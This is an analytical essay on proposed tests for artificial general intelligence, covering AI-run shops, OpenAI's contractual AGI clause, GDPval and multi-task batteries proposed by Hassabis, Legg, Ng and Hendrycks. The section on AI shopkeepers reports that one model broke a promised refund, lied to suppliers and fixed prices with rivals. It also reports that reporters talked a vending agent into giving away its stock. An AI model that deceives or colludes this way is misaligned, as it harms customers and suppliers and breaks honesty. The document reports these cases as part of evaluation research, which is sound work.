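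Very few competent shopkeepers could do that, so the stricter reading would wrongly fail a huge number of people. Hackaday (2023) complained that by this measure most people aren't intelligent either. Suleyman can reply that he wasn't testing for intelligence, but anyone who uses his test to identify AGI can't give that reply.

Hackaday also suggested that a simple spreadsheet script for picking investment funds might pass. With a 7% annual return, the script would take 34 years to pass, so Suleyman's deadline rules it out. The January version of the test, as Agarwal reports it, has no deadline.

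### Twenty gamblers

A program can pass by luck even when the test has a deadline. In a fair game of chance, a gambler who starts with $100,000 and can't borrow has at most a 10% chance of reaching $1 million before going broke. If a company lets 20 programs gamble, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. On average two will succeed, and their winnings will cover the stakes of all 20, so the company could expect to pass the test at no cost with programs that have no knowledge of business.

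Suleyman's test would require programs to sell products, and sales depend partly on luck. Someone who launches 20 novelty toys may have one hit without being any better at business than a competitor who had none. As with the Einstein test, developers should register every attempt in advance, and the same system should have to succeed repeatedly. A system with a 10% chance of succeeding by luck each time would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding three times in a row.

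### AI shopkeepers

The closest real trials have involved much smaller sums. In Project Vend, in spring 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. The model sold metal cubes at a loss and gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

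Newer models and better software improved the business. By December 2025 the project had shops in three cities and few loss-making weeks. But the agents were still naive. They were keen on a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until someone pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

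Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, which lets it compare models under the same conditions. In the second version, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers by email. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Both exceeded the tenfold increase Suleyman asked for, although Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. The models available in December 2026 are much stronger, so these results are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

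Opus 4.6 got part of its profit dishonestly. Andon Labs reported that the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and that it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with competing machines, it agreed with its rivals to fix prices. An examiner who looked only at the final balance would have given it credit for the dishonest profit too. Suleyman's condition that the money be made legally therefore matters, and someone would have to read thousands of emails to enforce it.

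A simulation also leaves out much of what makes business hard. The programmers decide how customers respond to prices, and a model can't discover a product they didn't think of. A real shop avoids that problem, but trading conditions change from month to month, so it is harder to tell whether a better result comes from a better model or from hot weather.

### The question Jensen Huang was answering

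In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a test involving a much larger sum to Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could essentially do Huang's job, which meant starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. He called the definition perhaps ridiculous, and asked whether such an AI was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*.

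Huang then qualified his claim, telling Fridman, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an AI agent making a simple app, a few billion people paying 50 cents to use it, and the company going out of business soon afterwards. He thought this was possible because many early websites were no more sophisticated than what an agent could build now. But he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

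Huang's example is a hypothetical company, so it shows at most that an AI might pass the test one day. It also meets only part of Fridman's definition. Huang's job is to run Nvidia, and an agent with no chance of building Nvidia can't do what he has done. An app that becomes a craze for two months is more a matter of luck, and if enough agents released enough apps, one could succeed without being unusually capable.

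### AGI as a contract term

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone using this definition as a test must first decide which work to count, how to value it and how good the humans are. OpenAI nevertheless used the definition in a contract involving a great deal of money.

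According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 2019 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter. Microsoft's commercial rights covered only pre-AGI technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies changed these terms over the next seven years.

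| Agreement | How the parties would know that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported | The system can also generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and the payments it received from OpenAI |
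| April 2026 | No AGI condition in the published terms | Nothing |

The $100 billion figure comes from documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024. It was roughly the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive, and was not based on any measure of intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that in early 2023 Microsoft was planning for a return of similar size.

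Profit alone would be a very poor sign of AGI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody thinks its search engine is a general intelligence. Some of that profit came from market power, since an American judge ruled the same year that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The contract did not allow a pass on profit alone, because it also required superior performance at most commercially valuable work, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

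The threshold was more likely to cause a false fail. If OpenAI and three competitors all built machines that could do any office job, and customers could easily switch between them, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the machines. The four companies might transform the economy and still make little profit, in which case OpenAI would not have AGI by the contract's standard. The contract required only the "ability" to generate the profits, but the parties could have argued for years over how much a system might have earned.

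Under the October 2025 terms, a panel would have settled such arguments. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to have an outside judge. The announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel or what evidence they would need.

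The arrangement lasted six months. The current terms date from 27 April 2026. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

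### "Welcome to the AGI era"

In October 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) joked that OpenAI had already had AGI for a month while Hassabis was still predicting it. On 3 September, Brockman had ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". QbitAI also dates Huang's "I think it's now" to that week, but he used those words with Fridman in March.

Brockman's statement was weaker than the headlines suggested. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports it as his personal belief, and Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

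It is also unclear what standard Brockman had in mind. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, connects his remark to the charter's definition. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, connects it to the model's skill at using a computer as a person does, by filling in forms, working through spreadsheets and moving between web pages. That skill matters for the charter's definition because a machine that can use ordinary software can attempt most office work, though not necessarily do it better than people.

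OpenAI's GDPval tests whether AI can match people at their jobs. It was the closest thing OpenAI had to a measure of AGI as the company defines it, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) noted that it was missing from the launch materials. OpenAI could have had many reasons for leaving it out.

Nobody outside OpenAI verified the claim. Brockman left it "up to the reader", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). American officials had examined the model before its release and asked for no changes, but their review was voluntary and gave them no power to approve or reject anything. Under OpenAI's contract six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel. By September 2026 a declaration had no effect on the contract, but it could help the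 company's image before a planned stock listing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* mentions the listing as commercial background.

### GDPval

OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025. The company chose 44 well-paid or numerous occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and estate agents, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours and produces a document, spreadsheet, drawing or similar product. Other professionals in the same field compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

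In the first GDPval results, graders rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about 71% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. If matching or beating experts in most GDPval comparisons met the charter's definition of AGI, AGI would have arrived by the end of 2025, but OpenAI didn't announce it then.

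OpenAI was right not to treat the score as proof of general intelligence. The score counts ties, and a machine that ties with an expert hasn't outperformed one. Each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas people at work often have to find out what their client wants, notice that a file is missing, or decide that the job isn't worth doing. The test also covers only occupations whose work is mostly digital, which leaves out plumbers and cooks.

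Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 complete projects from freelance workers, such as architectural plans, animations and video games, for their Remote Labor Index, another test from the same autumn. The best AI agent they tried produced work that a client would have accepted in only 2.5% of cases. Both tests measured paid work that people do at a computer, but the best systems came close to experts on the first and failed almost all of the second. Although models have improved greatly since, the gap shows how much the answer to whether AI can do most paid work depends on who picks the work.

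### What counts as most work

Even if every job were measured perfectly, someone would have to decide how to combine the measurements. In an economy of 100 workers, for example, 40 might work at desks and earn $100,000 a year each, while 60 do physical work and earn $40,000 each. A new AI might do all the desk work better than people but be unable to do any of the physical work.

| How the examiner counts | Share of work at which the AI is better | Is that most? |
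|---|---|---|
| By number of workers | 40 of 100, or 40% | No |
| By wages before the AI | $4.0 million of $6.4 million, or 62.5% | Yes |
| By price after the AI makes desk work 90% cheaper | $0.4 million of $2.8 million, or 14% | No |

The strangest result is in the last row, where the AI is as capable as before but stops being AGI because its own success has reduced the market value of what it does. Something similar happened to arithmetic. In the early twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations by hand for astronomers and engineers. Machines now do far more arithmetic than those people did, at so low a price that nobody would list it among the most valuable work in the economy.

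An examiner could avoid this by using the jobs and wages of a fixed year, such as 2018, when OpenAI published its charter. The result would then stop changing, but it would become less relevant each year as people moved into new jobs. OpenAI itself now seems less attached to the idea. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Altman published in April 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

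### The case for measuring work

The best argument for economic tests is that they measure something people need to know. A government planning for unemployment needs to know whether machines can do its citizens' jobs, and would learn little about that from a machine that rediscovered relativity. Suleyman makes a similar point when he writes that most of the world's GDP passes in some way through screens that an AI could use. A machine that passed his test would matter a great deal even if philosophers denied it was intelligent.

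Paid work is also harder to memorise than a set of questions, because customers change their minds and a supplier may go bankrupt before a delivery. The reporters who persuaded the AI running a vending machine to give away its stock found a weakness that a fixed list of questions probably would not have revealed.

Andrew Ng's proposal keeps these advantages without requiring anyone to make a lot of money. As Blockchain News describes it, an AI or a skilled person uses a computer with a web browser and video calls to do several days of work set by a judge. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and respond to feedback. The AI passes if it does as well as a human professional. An ordinary competent worker could pass, and a lucky product launch wouldn't help. But a judge can set only a few jobs, and a system that does those well may do others badly.

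Hassabis thinks these tests are too easy, because a machine could do a great deal of valuable work without being able to form a new hypothesis. Einstein's career supports his view. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 while working as a patent examiner in Bern, and his employer promoted him the following year. A test based on his paid work would have shown that he was a good patent examiner, but not that he could develop a new theory of physics.

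But a test that misses genius can still show whether a machine can take over a job. Einstein's employer needed a good patent examiner, and he was one. Some tasks that look easy to a Nobel laureate can also be hard for a machine, as GPT-6 Astra's trouble with routine office procedures showed.

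## Tests that combine thousands of tasks with experts hunting for failures

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg have each proposed testing a machine on thousands of different tasks, then having people spend weeks looking for something it can't do. This would detect a machine that does some things brilliantly and others badly. A system that could run a profitable shop or find a theory of gravity would still fail if it couldn't follow a film or learn a colleague's name.

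### From Turing's judge to a few hundred experts

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Hassabis said Turing probably meant his test as a thought experiment, because he hadn't specified what the judge should know or how much time the judge would have. Turing did mention an average interrogator and five minutes, but as part of a prediction, not as rules. Hassabis suggested replacing the Turing test with tests on "thousands, perhaps even millions of tasks", until they covered everything the mind can do.

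By July 2025 Hassabis had added human examiners. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he proposed that a system should first attempt tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do. Several hundred leading specialists, whom he called "the Terence Taos of each subject area" after the eminent mathematician, would then have a month or two to find an obvious flaw. If they found none, he thought we could be fairly confident that the system was fully general. He specified how much the judges should know and how long they would have, the two things he thought Turing had left out, but he didn't say what makes a flaw obvious.

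Fridman objected that experts would soon take the system's abilities for granted and focus on its weaknesses, although people have obvious weaknesses too. He wondered whether one astonishing result, like AlphaGo's move 37, would be more convincing than 10,000 tasks. Hassabis wanted both. The tasks would test whether the system was consistent, and "lighthouse moments", such as a new theory of physics or a game as good as Go, would show that it could invent.

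### Legg's search for ordinary failures

Legg's test also follows a set of tasks with a search for failures, but it requires only what people can typically do. He explained on Google DeepMind's podcast that examiners would collect thousands of tasks for which they knew typical human performance. A system that failed any of them would not be AGI. If it passed them all, a team would get a month or two to find another cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team could look inside the system, and finding one such task would be enough to fail it.

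He had described the same idea in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, where he admitted that nobody could ever list everything people can do, so a machine might have a gap nobody finds. But if people have made a real effort to find one and can't, he said, "for all practical purposes, you have an AGI."

The failures Legg had in mind in December 2025 were ordinary. A model shown a picture of two cars might not recognise that the one that looks smaller is bigger but further away, or it might miscount the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. Primary school teachers might be better than Nobel laureates at thinking up tests like these. Hassabis needs the laureates because he wants a machine to match the best that human brains have done.

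Legg's version also handles Fridman's objection better than Hassabis's does. If an expert complains that the system can't prove a new theorem, Legg's version doesn't count that as a failure, because people typically can't do it either. Hassabis's short description doesn't exclude the complaint.

### A job nobody has announced

In Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, proposed in January 2026, a judge devises several days of remote work and keeps the task secret until the test begins. Ng co-founded Google Brain, later led AI research at Baidu, and now teaches AI online and invests in AI companies. His reasons for the test reflect this background. In *how to test for artificial general intelligence*, he worries that talk of imminent AGI discourages students from entering certain fields and misleads executives about what to fund. He also fears an investment bubble. He would be pleased if every system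 failed his test, because lower expectations would make continued investment in AI more reliable. That aim is sensible, but as an investor in AI, Ng would also benefit from it.

Ng's test keeps Turing's idea that a judge may ask for anything, but it doesn't require the program to pass as human. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, which is very weak evidence of intelligence.

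The test's length of several days matters as much as its secrecy. Legg points out that nobody expects new employees to know everything when they arrive, but they do have to learn over time, and he considered such learning a weakness of the models of 2025. Ng's judge can train a system on Monday and check on Thursday whether it still remembers. The test's weakness is that each job takes days. A system that could do 80% of remote jobs would have an 80% chance of passing with one randomly chosen job and an 11% chance with ten. Ten jobs would therefore test generality much better, but would take weeks.

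### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, takes its tasks from human psychology and relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built the theory by applying factor analysis to more than a century of data on mental tests. This statistical method groups tests when people who do well on one also tend to do well on the others. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrower abilities at the bottom.

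Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities worth ten points each, and they count a system that scores 100% as AGI. Many of the questions are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or whether "tref" rhymes with "gref".

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
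| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as the gist of a story or a user's preferences.

These scores are now badly out of date. The definition's website, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. That November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 figures. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but the website had no newer score to check this against.

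The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus co-authored the definition but didn't rely on it when Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus instead used ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Forrester called this moving the goalposts. Marcus had made the same accusation against Legg in *No Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, calling Legg's typical-human standard a "subtle redefinition" of the AGI the two had discussed in public a year earlier.

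### What an average hides

A total score can hide a complete lack of one ability. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories. The system still gets nine points for its speed, and Reynolds asks whether anyone could call it generally intelligent. He also objects to scoring a system after testing it only once.

After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests. He could reason and hold a conversation, but he could hardly have learned a new office job. Whether we call him generally intelligent depends on whether we mean how well he thought or what he could do over a month.

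Hendrycks and colleagues accept the criticism of the total score. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also examines the simple average used to calculate the total. The table above shows how much the result depends on the method of combining the scores.

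| How to combine the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Leave out memory storage | 30% | 63% |
| Give memory storage 30% and the others equal shares of the rest | 21% | 44% |
| Give half the total to physical skill, and score it zero | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Use only the lowest score | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights also don't affect the pass mark, because a system needs full marks on every ability to reach 100%. They matter only for claims about how close a system is to AGI, such as "57% of the way there", which was never very meaningful.

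### Who chooses the tasks

Leaving out an ability affects who passes. One standard list in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll tradition has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones to measure the mind rather than its sensors or muscles. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, so a machine with a perfect mind and no body would get 50%.

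The theory can't settle this disagreement, but it makes cheating harder. Aguilera Briones notes that the ten abilities come from earlier psychology, so nobody can quietly drop one after a system fails the test for it. The choices about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight them came later and deserve separate scrutiny.

Legg once tried to derive the weights from mathematics. His doctoral thesis defines a system's intelligence as the sum of its scores in every environment a computer could simulate, each multiplied by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a K of 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one with a K of 20. But K depends on the programming language, and no language is the correct one. There is also no general way to calculate K. Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that human intelligence now seems to him the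 most natural reference point, which leaves the weights to human judgement.

He and his colleagues haven't written the list either. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) ranked systems from "emerging" to "superhuman". *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence* points out that they didn't provide a set of tasks or a way of choosing them, and that they asked other researchers to develop a "living benchmark".

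A newer DeepMind group, also including Legg, has made more progress. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing how reliable your own thinking is). They say earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, don't cover all of human cognition and lack a robust comparison with people. They would give the same tasks to an AI system and a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report the percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty.

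Good tests for half of these faculties didn't exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest to create tests of learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition and executive functions such as planning.

| Test | Tasks | Comparison | Search for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Tens of thousands of cognitive tasks | Everything the human brain can do | A few hundred leading experts, for a month or two |
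| Legg | Thousands of cognitive tasks | A typical person | A team that can look inside the system, for a month or two |
| Ng | Several days of secret remote work | A skilled professional | The judge devises the work freely |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten abilities | A well-educated adult | None |
| Burnell and colleagues | Private tests of ten faculties | A sample of adults with secondary education | None, but outsiders audit the tasks and results |

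For work, it matters a great deal which people a system is compared with. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers look for specialists rather than hiring people at random. A system could beat the average adult at accountancy and still be a terrible accountant.

### Does looking it up count?

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where an AI system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A model that can't store memories may reread a transcript of everything so far, and one that remembers facts unreliably may search the web. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on work that takes weeks, and that searching the web is no substitute for remembering your own experience.

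Hendrycks and colleagues have a point about long projects, but it is hard to say which workarounds are unfair. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which uses skill with language to make up for weaker reasoning, and the researchers let GPT-5 do this. People also use workarounds, such as keeping diaries and doing sums on paper.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools built into it, because that is what people will use. They concede that if a system can search the internet, a history quiz measures its searching and not its memory. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison to get the same tools. This seems the fairer rule for deciding whether a machine can match people, while Hendrycks and colleagues' approach is better for finding out why it fails.

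### How many failures are allowed?

When Legg says that failing any task is enough, he presumably means that the system should succeed at each kind of task about as often as people typically do. He can't mean one wrong answer, because a careful person who got 99.9% of answers right would make about ten mistakes in 10,000 answers and would have only about 1 chance in 22,000 of making none.

The examiners would then have to allow for chance. If their test of each task wrongly failed a human-level system 1% of the time, the system would fail about 100 out of 10,000 tasks by chance. The examiners could separate these from real weaknesses, which would show up every time, by testing the 100 tasks again with new questions. The system would fail about one of them again, and would probably pass that one in a third round.

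A harder problem is that people have gaps in their abilities. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) notes that many of us can't multiply 13 by 17, remember the name of someone we have just met, or recognise a coworker outside the office. A standard that is modest for one ability becomes demanding when a system must meet it for all of them at once. If Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties were independent of each other, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, though still a minority.

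Examiners could allow a system as many failures as an ordinary person has, but they would also need to check which tasks it failed. A hundred failures scattered across 10,000 tasks would resemble an ordinary person's uneven performance, but if all hundred involved judging distances in pictures, the system would lack that ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and sets a minimum for each, which would expose such a gap.

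Setting minimum scores can rule out people who are generally intelligent. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a deaf professor would lose all ten points for hearing and could never reach 100%. They acknowledge that 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything they test, not simply someone with a degree. Nobody would conclude that the professor lacks general intelligence, so a perfect score can't be necessary for it. Legg could reply that his standard is for machines, not people, but a machine that falls slightly short may still be as generally intelligent as many of us.

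### When the search finds nothing

If a system passed all 10,000 tasks in a random sample of everything people do, examiners could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of the rest. (With a failure rate of 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is about 5%.) But nobody can draw such a sample. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that human tasks have no standard distribution, and that there is no agreed way to add up human abilities. A list written by psychologists would probably contain many puzzles and very few everyday tasks, such as settling a dispute with a landlord.

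Experts hunting for failures don't need a random sample, because they can go straight to where they expect trouble. But the value of a search that finds nothing depends on how good the experts are. Examiners could measure this by first giving the experts other systems with weaknesses the examiners already know about. For example, if the examiners initially think there is a 50% chance that the new system has a serious gap, an unsuccessful search by experts who found nine out of ten known weaknesses would reduce that chance to 9%. If the experts had found only three out of ten, the chance would still be 41%. Neither Hassabis nor Legg mentions such a check in these interviews, and without one, an unsuccessful search is hard to interpret.

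The time limit is also arbitrary. Three hundred experts working full time for two months would spend about 100,000 hours looking for failures. Users of a popular chatbot spend more time than that with it every day, so a public release is a far larger search, though a less careful one.

In some tests, the experts might never stop finding failures. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will we know artificial general intelligence when we see it*, machines will go on making mistakes, and people will point to these as proof that AI isn't really intelligent. Under Legg's rule, a referee can at least settle such disputes by giving the same task to a hundred ordinary people. If most of them fail too, the mistake doesn't count.

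### Tasks the developers have seen

A system may pass a task because its developers trained it on that task. Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on questions very similar to the test, and they advise graders to reword the questions or write new ones. This is easier with their definition than with most benchmarks, because it describes kinds of task and gives only examples of the questions. Two graders may therefore give the same system different scores.

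Burnell and colleagues propose keeping the questions private and having an independent group check them. Keeping them private is hard because most leading models run on their owners' computers, so examiners have to send the questions to the company whose model they are testing.

Ng's judge and Legg's searchers avoid this by inventing new tasks, but each task is new only the first time it is used. If the searchers found that a system couldn't count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram, its developers could train it on 100,000 such diagrams and return a month later. This isn't necessarily cheating, since Legg says that collecting the right kind of data is one way to teach models visual reasoning. The searchers could test what the system had learned with a related task, such as counting the roads at a junction on a map. If it failed, it had learned the original task but not the underlying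 ability.

### Breadth against one great discovery

A program built only to search for theories of gravity might pass the Einstein test, but it would quickly fail any of these broad tests. A broad test is more likely to wrongly pass a system that lacks something nobody thought to test or knows how to test.

Creativity is the most important example. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because judging whether a new idea is good is highly subjective, and they test related abilities instead, such as switching between ways of thinking. A system could therefore beat almost everyone on all ten faculties without ever having an important new idea. Legg doesn't think this would stop it from being minimal AGI, since most people never have such an idea either. Hassabis would not call it AGI, which is why he also wants to see his lighthouse moments.

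The broad tests are much fairer to ordinary intelligence. Max Planck and Max Abraham, who didn't discover general relativity, would have had no trouble with Legg's cars or most of his other everyday tasks. A general system that fails these tests usually does so because it lacks one ability, such as hearing, or because the examiners allow too few mistakes.

Hassabis requires a system to pass both kinds of test, which makes a pass very strong evidence of general intelligence. Suppose 70% of general systems and 5% of other systems pass the broad test, while 60% of general systems and 10% of the others pass the Einstein test. If the results are independent, 42% of general systems and 0.5% of the others pass both. Passing both would then multiply the odds that a system is AGI by 84, but more than half of general systems would fail at least one test.
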